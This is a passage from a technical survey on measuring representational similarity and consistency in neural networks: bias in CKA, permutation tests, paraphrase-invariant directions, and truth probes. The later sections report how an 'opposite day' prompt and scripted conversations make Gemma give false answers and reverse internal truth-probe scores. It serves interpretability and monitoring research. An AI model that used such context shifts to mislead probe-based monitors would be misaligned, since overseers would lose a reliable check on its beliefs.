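Centring barely changes this. With 4,096 dimensions, the chance level is 0.98 for 100 inputs, 0.89 for 500 and 0.29 for 10,000. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) gives a more general formula for matrices of different widths, which reduces to this one when the widths are equal.

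The high score comes from the diagonals of CKA's two tables, where each input is compared with itself. These entries are the squared lengths of the states. They are large however the inputs are paired, and with few inputs they outweigh the other entries.

Related states get inflated scores too. Suppose each column of Y has a correlation of 0.5 with the matching column of X, which makes the true CKA 0.25. With 500 inputs and 4,096 dimensions, the same derivation gives an expected score of 0.92, compared with 0.89 for unrelated states. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) prove that for Gaussian states of this kind, if the number of inputs stays fixed, CKA approaches 1 as the width grows, whatever the true value.

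Real states don't have equal variance in every direction. For Gaussian states with unequal variances, the derivation gives a chance level of γ/(*n* + γ + 1), where the participation ratio γ replaces *d*. With 500 inputs, the chance level is 0.09 for a layer with γ = 50 and 0.50 for one with γ = 500. A plot of CKA across the layers of one network may therefore partly reflect changes in γ, even when every layer has the same width.

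Other measures have different chance levels. Gröger and colleagues show that two unrelated models share an average fraction of *k*/(*n* − 1) of each input's *k* nearest neighbours, which is 0.02 for ten neighbours among 500 inputs. In their simulations, RSA stayed near zero at every width, while Procrustes similarity rose with width much as CKA did.

### The debiased estimator

Debiased CKA leaves out the comparisons of inputs with themselves. Let K be XXᵀ with its diagonal set to zero, L be YYᵀ with its diagonal set to zero, and **1** be a column of *n* ones. Then

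H(K, L) = [ tr(KL) + (**1**ᵀK**1**)(**1**ᵀL**1**)/((*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)) − 2 · **1**ᵀKL**1**/(*n* − 2) ] / (*n*(*n* − 3))

debiased CKA = H(K, L) / √( H(K, K) · H(L, L) )

The term tr(KL) multiplies matching entries of the two tables and adds up the products. The other two terms centre the tables without restoring their diagonal entries. The result can be slightly negative when two sets of states are unrelated.

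Murphy and colleagues tested ordinary and debiased CKA by comparing brain recordings of people looking at pictures with the states of two image networks. Ordinary CKA was high for random numbers. Shuffling the recordings so that each was paired with the wrong picture lowered it only slightly for fMRI and not at all for MEG. Debiased CKA was about zero for random and shuffled data and positive only for correctly paired fMRI. It also recovered a known pattern, in which early visual areas resemble early network layers and later areas resemble later layers.

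Debiased CKA, by contrast, underestimates the true value when a recording covers only some of the neurons, as Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) found in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*. If both networks have participation ratio γ and the recording covers *Q* neurons of each, the score is multiplied by roughly 1/(1 + (γ − 1)/*Q*). With γ = 300 and *Q* = 200, perfect agreement scores about 0.40. Their estimator corrects for this by also leaving out the comparisons of neurons with themselves. A researcher needs this correction when storing a random 200 of a layer's 4,096 activations to save space, but not when recording all of them.

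A small bias remains in every version. One can estimate each of the three H terms without bias, but dividing by a square root reintroduces a little, and Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, show that no unbiased estimator of CKA exists. They study a distance that adds and subtracts the terms instead of dividing them, H(K, K) + H(L, L) − 2H(K, L), with further corrections for sampled neurons. It can be estimated without bias, and its error doesn't grow with the complexity of the inputs. However, it depends on the scale of the states, which is a drawback when comparing different networks but perhaps useful within one network, where a change of scale may matter.

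### The permutation test

Shuffling gives a chance level for any measure, without a formula. Gröger and colleagues set out the procedure:

1. Compute the score *s* with the rows correctly paired.
2. Shuffle the rows of Y and compute the score again. Do this at least 200 times.
3. Count the shuffled scores that are at least as high as *s*. If there are *c* of them among *K* shuffles, the *p*-value is (1 + *c*)/(*K* + 1). With 200 shuffles it can't be lower than 1/201, or about 0.005.
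4. For a calibrated score, sort the 201 scores, take the 191st as the threshold τ, and compute (*s* − τ)/(1 − τ). Anything below zero counts as zero.

In the example with a true CKA of 0.25, using the average chance level as the threshold recovers that value: (0.918 − 0.891)/(1 − 0.891) = 0.25. Using the 191st score instead gives a slightly lower calibrated score, because the 191st score is slightly higher than the average. The test takes little compute for CKA and RSA, because a shuffle only rearranges tables that already exist. Gröger and colleagues report that 200 shuffles of linear CKA added 20 milliseconds per pair of layers on one graphics card.

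Researchers who report the best score across many layers have to run the same search on shuffled data. Two models with 32 layers each have 1,024 pairs of layers, and the highest of 1,024 chance scores is well above a typical one. The correct procedure is to apply one shuffle to all layers, score every pair, keep the maximum, repeat this with new shuffles, and compare the real maximum with the shuffled maxima. Calibrating each pair separately and then taking the maximum still inflates the score. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) uses this correction.

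A full shuffle is the wrong test when the inputs come in groups. If 500 questions cover 50 topics, a full shuffle breaks the link between topics as well as between questions, so a score above chance may only mean that the model distinguishes the topics. Shuffling within topics tests whether it distinguishes questions on the same topic. Gröger and colleagues say that grouped inputs need restricted shuffles for the *p*-value to be valid.

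Xiong and colleagues object that a zero point found by resampling doesn't remove the bias from sampling only some inputs and neurons. This objection seems right for the calibrated score, which recovers the true value in the Gaussian example but isn't guaranteed to do so elsewhere. It matters less for the *p*-value, which only requires that the pairing be arbitrary if there is no relation. In practice, Gröger and colleagues found that calibrated and debiased CKA agreed closely.

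### Do models converge as they scale?

Calibration has changed the interpretation of one well-known result. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which is that neural networks come to represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they scale, even if some learn from images and others from text. Part of the evidence was that better-performing language models were more similar to vision models. But larger models usually have wider states and more layers, and both raise the chance level.

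Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison with 1,024 pairs of images and texts and 204 pairs of models. The ratio of width to number of inputs ran from 0.19 to 8. For Gaussian states with equal variance in every direction, that alone would move the chance level of CKA from about 0.16 to 0.89. They then correlated each similarity score with the language model's capability, before and after calibration:

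| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Share of 10 nearest neighbours in common | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| CKNNA, 10 neighbours | 0.87 | 0.87 |

They conclude that the global trend largely disappears, which slightly overstates the result for linear CKA, where a correlation of 0.45 remains. The debiased version is more informative. It corrects for width but not for the search for the best pair of layers, and its correlation was still 0.65 until calibration covered the search as well. The trend in shared neighbours did not weaken, so more capable models do seem to agree increasingly on which inputs are close together, though they do not agree on how far apart those neighbours are.

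This result is compatible with Wu and Khosla's finding that language models agree more globally than locally, though the two may look like opposites. Wu and Khosla point out that their finding is about the level of agreement within a pair of models, while this one is about how agreement changes with capability.

All 204 pairs were significantly more similar than chance on both global and local measures. A small *p*-value shows only that some relation exists, so a coherence metric also needs an estimate of its strength.

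### Intervals, ceilings and untrained networks

A bootstrap interval shows how much a score might change with a different sample of questions. The bootstrap should resample whole groups of related inputs. If 100 questions with five rewordings each give 500 rows, resampling single rows treats them as 500 independent observations and makes the interval too narrow. Each resample should instead draw 100 questions with replacement and include all five rewordings of each. After perhaps 1,000 resamples, with the score recomputed each time, the middle 95% of the scores is the interval.

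This resampling works well for the mean cosine and for margins. CKA and RSA need more care, because a question drawn twice is compared with its own copy. A resample of *n* single rows contains on average *n* − 1 such comparisons, counting both orders. That is almost as many as the *n* self-comparisons that debiased CKA leaves out, so the bias returns. For RSA, one can drop these pairs, but for debiased CKA it is easier to leave out one group at a time and estimate the error from how much the score changes (the jackknife). Xiong and colleagues recommend a bootstrap over inputs and neurons together for their distance, but warn that it is unreliable when the true distance is near zero, where a permutation test works better.

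The highest score one can reasonably expect is often below 1. A trivial change to the input, such as an extra space or a different greeting before the question, gives a better estimate of this ceiling than running the same input twice, which produces almost identical states in most language models. Suppose the centred cosine is 0.93 after trivial changes, 0.85 between paraphrases and 0.05 between unrelated questions. The paraphrase score is then (0.85 − 0.05)/(0.93 − 0.05), or 91%, of the way from the unrelated-question score to the ceiling. Without the ceiling, a reader might attribute the whole gap between 0.85 and 1 to the rewording.

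Khaous and Wisniewski estimated a ceiling for their vowel measurements by splitting the recordings in half and comparing the halves, which gave a median reliability of 0.997. They warn that the measurements could still be wrong, since a systematic error in tracking the vowels' resonances would appear in both halves. Similarly, a probe that tracks the word "not" instead of falsehood would give very stable scores under trivial changes.

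They also ran networks of the same architectures with random weights, which had a median RSA of 0.50 with the acoustic layout of the vowels, compared with 0.90 for the trained networks. If they had used only shuffled pairs, the chance level would have been near zero, and the whole 0.90 would have seemed to come from training. Paraphrases raise the same problem because they usually share words, and even an untrained language model will tend to give similar average states to sentences with the same words. To show that a model has learned to treat paraphrases alike, researchers therefore need to compare it with its untrained counterpart as well as with shuffled pairs.

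## Measuring consistency across rephrasings

Tests of whether a model represents two wordings of a question alike usually use groups of sentences. Each group has an anchor (the original question), rewordings that keep its meaning, and near misses that look much like the anchor but mean something else. If the model's representations are consistent, rewording the question should move them less than changing its meaning does.

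### Building the groups

With "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" as the anchor, a group could include these four questions:

| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Most words shared with the anchor | Can sound travel through the vacuum of outer space? | Can light travel through the vacuum of space? |
| Few words shared with the anchor | Is empty space able to carry a noise? | Is empty space able to carry a sunbeam? |

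The two rows are there because word overlap is easy to mistake for meaning. The questions about a noise and a sunbeam share equally few words with the anchor, so word overlap can't explain a difference between them. *Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models* (2025) builds its test sets for models of images and text in much the same way. It replaces a single word to change a caption's meaning, and makes the same kind of replacement in paraphrases of the caption.

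Some near misses should have the same answer as the anchor question, such as "Can birds travel through the vacuum of space?" Otherwise the states might differ only because the model is about to output "Yes" instead of "No".

Consistency also depends on the kind of rewording. *PSF-Med* (2026) measured how often medical vision-language models change their answer when someone rewords the question. On one benchmark the rate ranged from 3.3% to 36.8% depending on the model, but the gap between kinds of rewording was larger than the gap between most models. Switching between asking whether something is present and asking whether it is absent changed the most answers, and replacing single words changed the fewest. The paper measured outputs, but internal scores probably also depend on the mix of rewordings, so it is best to report them separately for each kind.

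Changing a question's format can change which information a model uses to answer it. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) replaced the internal states at the text tokens with states from another run, and recorded whether the model's answer followed the text states or the image. For questions about the relative position of two objects, between 86.5% and 98% of answers followed the text states, regardless of the question's wording. In recognition tasks, however, switching between multiple-choice and open questions changed which source the answers followed. This is another reason, besides inflated CKA and RSA scores, to use one format throughout.

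The same design works for images. *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) estimates a model's uncertainty from its states across paraphrases. For images, it suggests adding noise too faint to see and treating the noisy copies as paraphrases.

### Within-group and between-group closeness

Once the states are recorded at a fixed layer and token position, let *w* be the average cosine between wordings of the same question and *b* the average cosine between questions with different meanings. The score is

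consistency = (*w* − *b*) / (1 − *b*)

The consistency score is one minus the distance ratio proposed in the first section, with 1 − cosine similarity as the distance. It is 1 if the states for all wordings of a question point in the same direction, and 0 if they are no closer together than the states for different questions.

Suppose one layer has an average cosine of 0.95 within groups and 0.90 between them, and another layer has 0.80 and 0.20. The first layer scores (0.95 − 0.90)/(1 − 0.90) = 0.5, and the second scores (0.80 − 0.20)/(1 − 0.20) = 0.75. The second layer is more consistent despite its lower raw cosine within groups, because anisotropy raises the cosines between all representations in the first layer.

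Including *b* in the score guards against collapse, which can occur when agreement between paraphrases is the only goal. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes an early attempt to train a model only to give the same output for paraphrases. The model learned to give the same answer to every question. Adding a penalty for wrong answers fixed this.

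The score also depends on which questions go into *b*. If the groups are too easy to tell apart, almost any network does well. Suppose the layer that scored 0.75 against unrelated questions has an average cosine of 0.90 between anchors and near misses. Its score against near misses is then (0.80 − 0.90)/(1 − 0.90) = −1, which means that the average cosine distance from the anchors is twice as large for rewordings as for near misses. Both scores are worth reporting, because this layer looks suitable for sorting questions by topic but may not be suitable for identifying which claim the model is representing.

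Averages can hide bad groups, so it also helps to count how often a rewording is closer to its anchor than a near miss is. The chance level is 50%, and a few extreme distances can't dominate the result.

### Separating meaning from wording

Even if the whole state gets a low score, part of it may be consistent. Dasgupta, Tanvir and Zhong (2026), in *Invariant Features in Language Models*, try to find that part. They take the state of the anchor and compute the difference Δ*z* between it and the state of every other sentence in the group. They then form one matrix from the *n* rewordings and another from the *m* sentences with a changed meaning:

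S_same = (1/*n*) Σ Δ*z* Δ*z*ᵀ over the rewordings

S_diff = (1/*m*) Σ Δ*z* Δ*z*ᵀ over the changed meanings

They call these sensitivity covariances. For a direction *v* of length 1, *v*ᵀS*v* is the average squared distance that the states move along *v*. The useful directions are those along which a change of meaning moves the state a lot and a rewording moves it little, so that the ratio

λ = *v*ᵀS_diff *v* / *v*ᵀS_same *v*

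is high. Finding them means solving a generalised eigenvalue problem:

S_diff *v* = λ S_same *v*

In two dimensions, suppose S_diff is diag(4, 1) and S_same is diag(0.5, 2). Along the first axis, changes in meaning move the state by 4 (in squared distance) and rewordings move it by 0.5, so the ratio is 8. Along the second axis, the ratio is 1/2 = 0.5. Projecting the states onto the first axis keeps most of the effect of meaning and removes most of the effect of wording, which raises the ratio of total squared movement from 5/2.5 = 2 to 8.

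Real models have thousands of dimensions and each group has few rewordings, so S_same is zero along most directions and the ratio is undefined there. Dasgupta and colleagues prevent this by adding a small constant to the diagonal of S_same. They keep the 32 directions with the highest ratios and call the projection of the state onto them the invariant part and the rest the nuisance part.

The method was tested on nine language models with 4 to 16 billion parameters, using 57,400 sentences in 1,400 groups. Each group has an anchor sentence, 20 rewordings of it and 20 sentences with a different meaning. Half of the sentences with a different meaning stay on the anchor's topic, such as "What is the national currency of France?" for an anchor about France's official language, and the other half change the topic completely. The directions were fitted on half of each group and tested on the other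 half, using the state at the last token.

They first took the difference between the average states of two groups and measured how much of its squared length fell outside the invariant subspace. Only about 1 to 2% fell outside, compared with between a quarter and three quarters in most layers when they used the same number of ordinary principal components.

They also swapped parts of states between sentences. They replaced one part of an anchor's state with the same part of a donor sentence's state, ran the remaining layers, and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. The measure was KL divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions. The ranges are across models:

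| Donor sentence | Invariant part swapped | Nuisance part swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording of the anchor | 0.03–0.05 | 0.12–0.15 |
| Changed meaning, same group | 0.34–0.43 | 0.11–0.14 |
| Different group | about 0.98 | 0.01–0.11 |

### Doubts about the invariant part

Much of the strong result in the middle column follows from how the method chose the directions. It picked directions along which rewordings barely move the state, so swapping in a rewording's invariant part changes the state only slightly, which usually has little effect on the output. It also picked them so that changes in meaning move the state further. Since the test sentences were new, the directions do generalise to other wordings of the same question. To show that they matter especially for the output, one would also have to move the state by the same distance in other directions and compare the effects.

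The 1 to 2% result isn't due to chance, because 32 random directions in a space of 4,096 would leave about 99% outside. But it tests only half of the claim, since a subspace that contained everything would leave 0% outside and still keep all the effects of wording. Measuring the share of the movement caused by new rewordings that falls outside the subspace would test the other half, and that share should be high.

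The effect of the nuisance part is harder to dismiss. Swapping in a rewording's nuisance part changed the output about three times as much as swapping in its invariant part. Dasgupta and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that the nuisance part still contains some meaning. If so, a donor from a different group should have a larger effect than a rewording, but its effect was smaller, at least in the three groups for which they report it. The effect also depends on depth, since swapping the nuisance part at layers 3, 5 and 8 changed the output by less than 0.01. Later layers use whatever this part contains, so anyone who claims that the model treats two wordings alike has to account for it.

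Each group also gets its own invariant subspace, so the method doesn't provide a single direction that works for many questions, which a truth probe needs. The ratios λ are not very informative by themselves. With ten rewordings in 4,096 dimensions, there are nearly always directions along which no rewording moved the state, so even random vectors would produce very high ratios. Because the fit uses only ten sentences with changed meanings, at most ten of the 32 directions can have a ratio above zero, and the rest are filler. This fits with their finding that swaps had nearly the same effect with 1, 10 or 32 directions.

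Finally, the sentences are synthetic, and some of the labels are doubtful. For an anchor about the "cognitive benefits" of regular meditation, a sentence about its "mental effects" counts as a rewording, while one about its "psychological benefits" counts as a change of meaning. A consistent model looks inconsistent if a supposed paraphrase changes the meaning or a supposed near miss preserves it. People who don't know the intended labels should therefore sort a sample of the pairs, and any pairs they disagree on should go into a separate category. Dasgupta and colleagues did run a separate test with ambiguous sentences, such as "I saw the man with a telescope".

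### Directions shared by all questions

In *Invariant Atoms*, a follow-up that shares an author with the subspace paper, Ahtesham and Zhong (2026) look for directions that work across questions. For each of seven models, they train one dictionary of 256 directions, called atoms, on 64,093 sentences in 1,400 groups. The training rebuilds each change of meaning from at most 32 atoms and penalises atoms that respond to rewordings. The score is again a ratio: the squared movement along the atoms caused by a change of meaning, divided by the average squared movement caused by rewordings in the same group.

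Along random directions, this ratio was between 0.57 and 0.86. Random directions sample the whole state evenly, so rewording a sentence typically moved the state further than changing its meaning did. A consistency score against near misses would probably be negative in all seven models. This is less damning than it sounds, because the rewordings are drastic (casual, technical, verbose), while many of the meaning changes replace only one word. Some rewordings also turn questions into commands, so the last token, where the state was recorded, may change from a question mark to a full stop.

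Along the learned atoms, the average ratio rose to between 1.05 and 2.05, but it varied widely with the type of change. In the four models with detailed results, it was 1.69 to 4.82 for negation, 1.46 to 2.32 for changes of time, 0.60 to 0.83 for changed attributes, and 0.49 to 0.58 for swapped entities, such as whales for dolphins. So even directions trained to ignore wording respond more to a rewording than to a changed attribute or entity. The result for negation is encouraging for people who build truth probes, and it agrees with Wu and Khosla's finding that negation and logical scope affect the geometry more than word order does.

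When Ahtesham and Zhong trained the atoms only to reconstruct changes in meaning, the ratio fell to between 0.58 and 1.02. Sparse autoencoders also learn by reconstruction, so there is no reason to assume their features are invariant to wording.

The atoms generalize reasonably well to new material. On groups not used in training, the ratio was above 1 for six of the seven models. It was above 1 for every model when two styles of rewording were excluded from training and used for testing. For simplified and verbose rewordings, though, it was only 60 to 69% of the ratio for the styles seen in training. Individual atoms are less consistent between training runs. Across five runs with different seeds, only 24 to 47% of matched atoms had a cosine above 0.9 between runs, even though all five started from the same directions.

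They removed the atoms that encode a change of meaning from the state of the changed sentence. At the median, this closed 7 to 29% of the gap between the model's output for that sentence and its output for the anchor. They also ran a control that the subspace paper lacks, removing the same amount along other atoms, which closed almost none of the gap. This is better evidence than the subspace paper's that the model uses the meaning-change atoms, although most of the gap remains.

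They also matched new rewordings to the nearest of the 1,400 anchors, a demanding version of the within-against-between comparison. Depending on the model, they found the right anchor for 29 to 46% of rewordings using the atoms and 20 to 29% using 256 principal components. Chance is 0.07%. The states clearly carry information about which question was asked, but most rewordings were closer to the anchor for a different question. Each topic has about five groups, so many of those other questions may be closely related to the right one.

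These results make the 1 to 2% from the local method look less general. Reconstructing a change of meaning from the shared atoms leaves an error about 70% as long as the change itself, or roughly half of its squared length. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since one concerns differences between group averages and the other concerns single sentences. Still, directions fitted to one question at a time seem to overstate how neatly meaning separates from wording.

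### Translations

Translation is an extreme case of rephrasing. The English and French versions of the sound question share hardly any words, so a high score could not come from word overlap. Dasgupta and colleagues list multilingual inputs among those they have not yet tested.

The procedure needs two changes for translations. All French sentences may share a component that English ones lack, which would lower every cosine between the languages. Subtracting each language's mean removes this component, but also hides a shift that could break a probe trained only on English. It is therefore useful to report the score with and without the subtraction, along with the probe's margins in each language. The near misses should also come in both languages. An English question lying closer to a French near miss than to its own French translation is a clear failure, but lying closer to an English near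 miss may only reflect the shared language.

### Does internal agreement predict correct answers?

If similar states are a sign that a model has a settled view of a question, they might help to pick out its correct answers. Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Consistency for Accurate and Coherent LLM Answer Aggregation*, tested this idea. They asked a model the same multiple-choice question 6 or 12 times, with reasoning before each answer, and grouped the responses by their final answer. The standard method, called self-consistency, picks the answer with the most votes. Their method scores each answer *a* by

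*V*(*a*) = λ · consistency(*a*) + (1 − λ) · frequency(*a*)

Here consistency is the average cosine similarity between the model's internal states for the responses that chose *a*, recorded just before the model names its choice, and frequency is *a*'s share of the votes. λ is a weight between 0 and 1, unrelated to the ratio above. Suppose 7 of 12 responses choose A, with an average cosine of 0.80, and 5 choose B, with 0.98. With λ = 0.5, A scores 0.69 and B scores 0.70, so B wins despite having fewer votes. With λ = 0.4, A wins. The weight and the layer were chosen on half of the questions, and accuracy was measured on the rest.

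The experiment covered four models and four datasets. The accuracies below are only for questions on which the responses disagreed, because all the methods pick the same answer when they agree:

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 2 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 52.9% | 44.7% | 48.6% | 52.3% |
| Agreement judged by a separate language model | +1.06 | +0.84 | +1.07 | +0.55 |
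| Agreement of raw states | +1.84 | +0.89 | +1.32 | +0.76 |
| Agreement of sparse autoencoder features | +1.73 | +1.10 | +1.40 | +0.89 |

Internal agreement carries only a little information about correctness. The fairest comparison is with the separate model, which uses only the responses and scores how far they support one another. Raw states improve on that baseline by 0.05 to 0.78 percentage points. Jiang and colleagues also warn that a model that is confidently and systematically wrong may have very similar states each time.

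The rewordings in this experiment made only mild changes to the instruction to reason, such as asking for a brief justification instead of short explanations, and the question stayed the same. The result therefore concerns agreement between lines of reasoning more than agreement between wordings of a question.

Jiang and colleagues also asked another model, DeepSeek-R1, which set of responses was more coherent when the votes were split 6–6 or 5–7 between two answers. Agreement of sparse autoencoder features picked the same set as DeepSeek-R1 in 82 to 99% of cases, while agreement of raw states did so in only 45 to 73%, where 50% is chance. Yet both metrics improved accuracy by almost the same amount, so a metric can match a judge's idea of coherent reasoning much more closely without being much better at finding correct answers.

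Having a model answer a question many times takes a lot of compute. *Understanding Consistency Through Internal Representations in Large Vision-Language Models*, presented at ICML 2026, tries to predict from a single run whether a model will answer consistently across paraphrased or restyled inputs. The hypothesis is that inputs with stable answers have internal states in familiar regions of the space, while inputs with unstable answers have states that deviate from those regions before the model has written anything. The paper reports predictive signals in both the internal states and the output logits, which are the model's scores for each possible next token. The logits are therefore the natural baseline, because if a predictor that uses only logits does equally well on new questions, there is no need to record the internal states.

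In *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models*, Mann, Saravanan and colleagues used probes on internal states to predict a related property, whether an answer is reliable, in three families of models. In the strongest settings, the probes reached an AUROC above 0.95, which means that a randomly chosen reliable answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unreliable one more than 95% of the time. This doesn't show that internal states predict consistency equally well, because a probe trained to detect reliability should give a low score to a model that is consistently wrong.

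## Measuring consistency over a conversation

Someone may ask a chatbot "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" in the first message or in the fortieth. The wording is the same in both cases, so any difference between the model's internal states comes from the text in between. Whether that difference is a fault depends on the content of that text.

### The replica test

Researchers who study recurrent networks already had a test for this kind of dependence. A recurrent network passes its state from one time step to the next, so its response to an input can depend on the state it started in. In the replica test, two copies of a network receive the same input signal from different starting states, and the researcher correlates their responses. Lymburn, Khor and colleagues (2019), in *Consistency in Echo-State Networks*, applied it to networks whose internal connections are random and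 fixed, so that training adjusts only the output weights. The score for node *i* is

γᵢ² = ⟨ *x̄*ᵢ(*t*) *x̄*ᵢ′(*t*) ⟩

where *x*ᵢ and *x*ᵢ′ are the node's activity in the two copies, the bar means rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1, and the angle brackets mean an average over time. Averaged over all nodes, the score is 1 if the starting state has no lasting effect and about 0 if the responses are unrelated. A node that never changes has no variance to rescale, so a dead network can't get a perfect score.

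Strengthening the internal connections eventually made the networks inconsistent, because small differences between the copies grew instead of dying out. Even then, some of the output stayed reliable. In a network with an average score of 0.19, weighted sums of nodes trained to reproduce recent inputs were much more consistent than the network as a whole. In another, with an average of 0.15, about 30% of directions scored above the average and some scored very high. A probe reads only one direction, so it may still work when the whole state has a low score.

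The design carries over to language models fairly directly. Different preceding texts replace the different starting states, and the same question replaces the input signal. Each question needs its own copy of the conversation, because otherwise the first question becomes part of the context for the second.

Unlike an echo-state network, which ought to forget its starting state, a language model ought to use the conversation. So the test needs general questions as well as questions about the conversation's topic.

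### What the context adds to every state

Comparing whole states across contexts is harder than comparing them across rewordings, because the context affects the state of every token. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) recorded the states of two language models as they processed ordinary text. The states occupied more dimensions as the text went on, and the correlations between neighbouring states changed with position. The states of the previous 500 tokens could account for up to 80% of the variance of the current one, whereas 500 arbitrary directions in a 4,000-dimensional space would account for 12.5% of the variance of a random state.

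Suppose that 80% of a state's squared length comes from the conversation and 20% from the question, and that the parts are unrelated. Two different questions in the same conversation then have a cosine of 0.8, but the same question in two different conversations has a cosine of only 0.2. Subtracting each conversation's mean over a common set of questions raises the cosine for the same question across conversations to 1. As with translations, it is best to report the size of the shift this removes.

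States change with position whatever the topic, so the right control is a neutral conversation of the same length. If the average margin is 4 with no context, 3.5 after forty messages about gardening and −2 after forty messages about the topic under study, length probably accounts for 0.5 of the total drop of 6 and content for the other 5.5.

Lubana and colleagues also show that the usual training objective for sparse autoencoders implicitly assumes that features are independent across tokens and that the number of features needed stays about the same throughout. Neither assumption fits what they measured. On short stories, the sparse autoencoders' features resembled the fast-changing part of the states (CKA of 0.54) more than the slow-changing part (0.35 to 0.37). Their alternative method splits each state into a part predictable from the context and a new part. The predictable part resembled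 the slow-changing part much more closely (0.75) than the sparse autoencoders' features did. A metric built on ordinary sparse autoencoder features could easily miss a slow drift over a conversation.

### Margins before and after a conversation

Lampinen and colleagues read a single direction instead of the whole state. They put the same questions to the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 with no context and at successive points in a conversation, and added up the margins:

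margin = Σᵢ [ φ(*q*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ⁺) − φ(*q*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ⁻) ]

Here *a*ᵢ⁺ is the correct answer to question *q*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ⁻ is the wrong one, and φ is the probe's score. Dividing by the number of questions gives an average, which makes sets of different sizes comparable.

A language model wrote yes/no questions and then rewrote each one so that the opposite answer was correct, and the results were checked by hand. Half of the correct answers are "Yes" and half are "No", so a probe gains nothing by favouring one word.

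The margin does not change when both answers' scores shift equally. Suppose the correct answer scores 3 and the wrong one 1 before a conversation, and they score −1 and −3 afterwards. The margin is 2 both times, but a monitor that flags every answer with a score below zero would now flag both. A milder shift of this kind occurred in one of the conversations, where both kinds of answer drifted towards the non-factual side. Plotting the two scores separately, as well as the margin, would show such shifts.

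A short prompt was enough to reverse the scores of a probe fitted only on questions without context. In the prompt, the user says that it is opposite day and asks for reversed answers, and the model gives two, such as that the Earth is about a million times larger than the sun. After this, the probe scored wrong answers to unrelated science questions above the correct ones. A probe for ethics reversed in the same way, and so did the probes for another model, Qwen3 14B.

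Lampinen and colleagues suspected that the probe had learned which answer the model was expected to give, which is normally the true one. They refitted it on a mixture of questions with no context and questions after the opposite-day prompt, both labelled with the true answers, and used this more robust probe from then on.

In the main test, the experimenters replayed two scripts as if Gemma had written them, although it had written neither. In one, a model talks about its own consciousness. In the other, a model starts by describing the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. In both, the margins on generic questions stayed roughly the same, while the margins on the conversation's topic became negative. This reversal appeared in nearly every layer where the probe worked at all. The result was similar when the experimenters repeated the user's side of the consciousness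 conversation and let Gemma write its own replies. It was also similar with a probe found by contrast-consistent search, which needs no labelled answers, although that probe was often unreliable on generic questions too.

The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 showed a somewhat weaker reversal, and the 4-billion version showed little change. Qwen3 14B couldn't be included because it got only 52.2% of the consciousness questions right with no context, leaving no baseline for measuring a change.

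The answers that Gemma itself gave changed along with the margins:

| Questions | No context | Opposite day | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Model identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | – | 0% |

The row for model identity complicates the claim that generic questions were unaffected. Lampinen and colleagues count questions such as "Are you a large language model?" as generic, but these are relevant to a conversation that ends with the model as a god, and accuracy on them fell by more than a quarter. Whether a question is generic depends on the conversation, so the questions have to be sorted again for each conversation.

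These percentages could come from as few as 22 consciousness questions and 18 chakra questions. Even with so few questions, drops of 50 and 78 points are too large to be sampling error. But two conversations, both chosen because they are dramatic, can't show how common such reversals are in ordinary use. Resampling the questions gives a confidence interval for these two conversations only, so a claim about conversations in general would require testing many conversations.

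Keeping the two sets of questions separate is also important, because a combined average can hide reversals in the smaller set. If 90 generic questions have an average margin of +4 and 10 topical ones average −2, the overall average is (90 × 4 − 10 × 2)/100 = 3.4. That looks like a slight weakening, although every topical question may have reversed. Reporting the share of questions with a negative margin for each set would reveal the reversals.

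### Why a margin might reverse

The obvious explanation is that the model's represented judgement has changed. The direction would still separate what the model treats as true from what it treats as false, but the claims about chakras would have moved from one group to the other. If so, the old probe should still work on generic questions late in the conversation, and it did. The model should also apply the new judgement to related questions. For example, if it now represents sound as travelling through a vacuum, it should say that an astronaut could hear a distant explosion, even if nobody has mentioned explosions. Lampinen and colleagues didn't test for such consequences.

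Alternatively, the concept may have moved to another direction. One can test this by refitting the probe on generic questions asked late in the conversation and applying it to the topical ones. If the old probe gives a margin of −2 and the new one gives +3, the information is still there and the old probe is out of date. One can also compute the cosine between the two probes' weight vectors. Even two probes fitted on different halves of the early questions won't match exactly, so their cosine is the highest value to expect between the early and late probes. If the halves have a cosine of 0.90 and the early and late probes have one of 0.88, the direction has hardly moved.

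The stable margins on generic questions are good evidence that the direction did not move for all questions, but it might have moved for the topical ones alone. Refitting the probe on the topical questions may not settle this, because a probe trained on reversed scores can succeed just by flipping its sign. The cosine between the old and new directions would then be −1, which doesn't explain why the scores reversed.

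A direction in a model's internal state can reverse without a change in the model's judgement. *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (2026) used contexts that state two facts, such as that Ruby eats the tuna and Simon eats the guava, followed by a question about one of the two people. Switching the question from one person to the other moved the state in a direction that stayed the same when the names changed. When the order of the two facts changed, the direction approximately reversed, with cosines of −0.93, −0.82 and −0.85 in three models. All three models had correctly answered every question used to find these directions. The scores of a fixed probe along this direction would reverse whenever the order changed, and someone who looked only at the scores could mistake that for confusion about who eats what.

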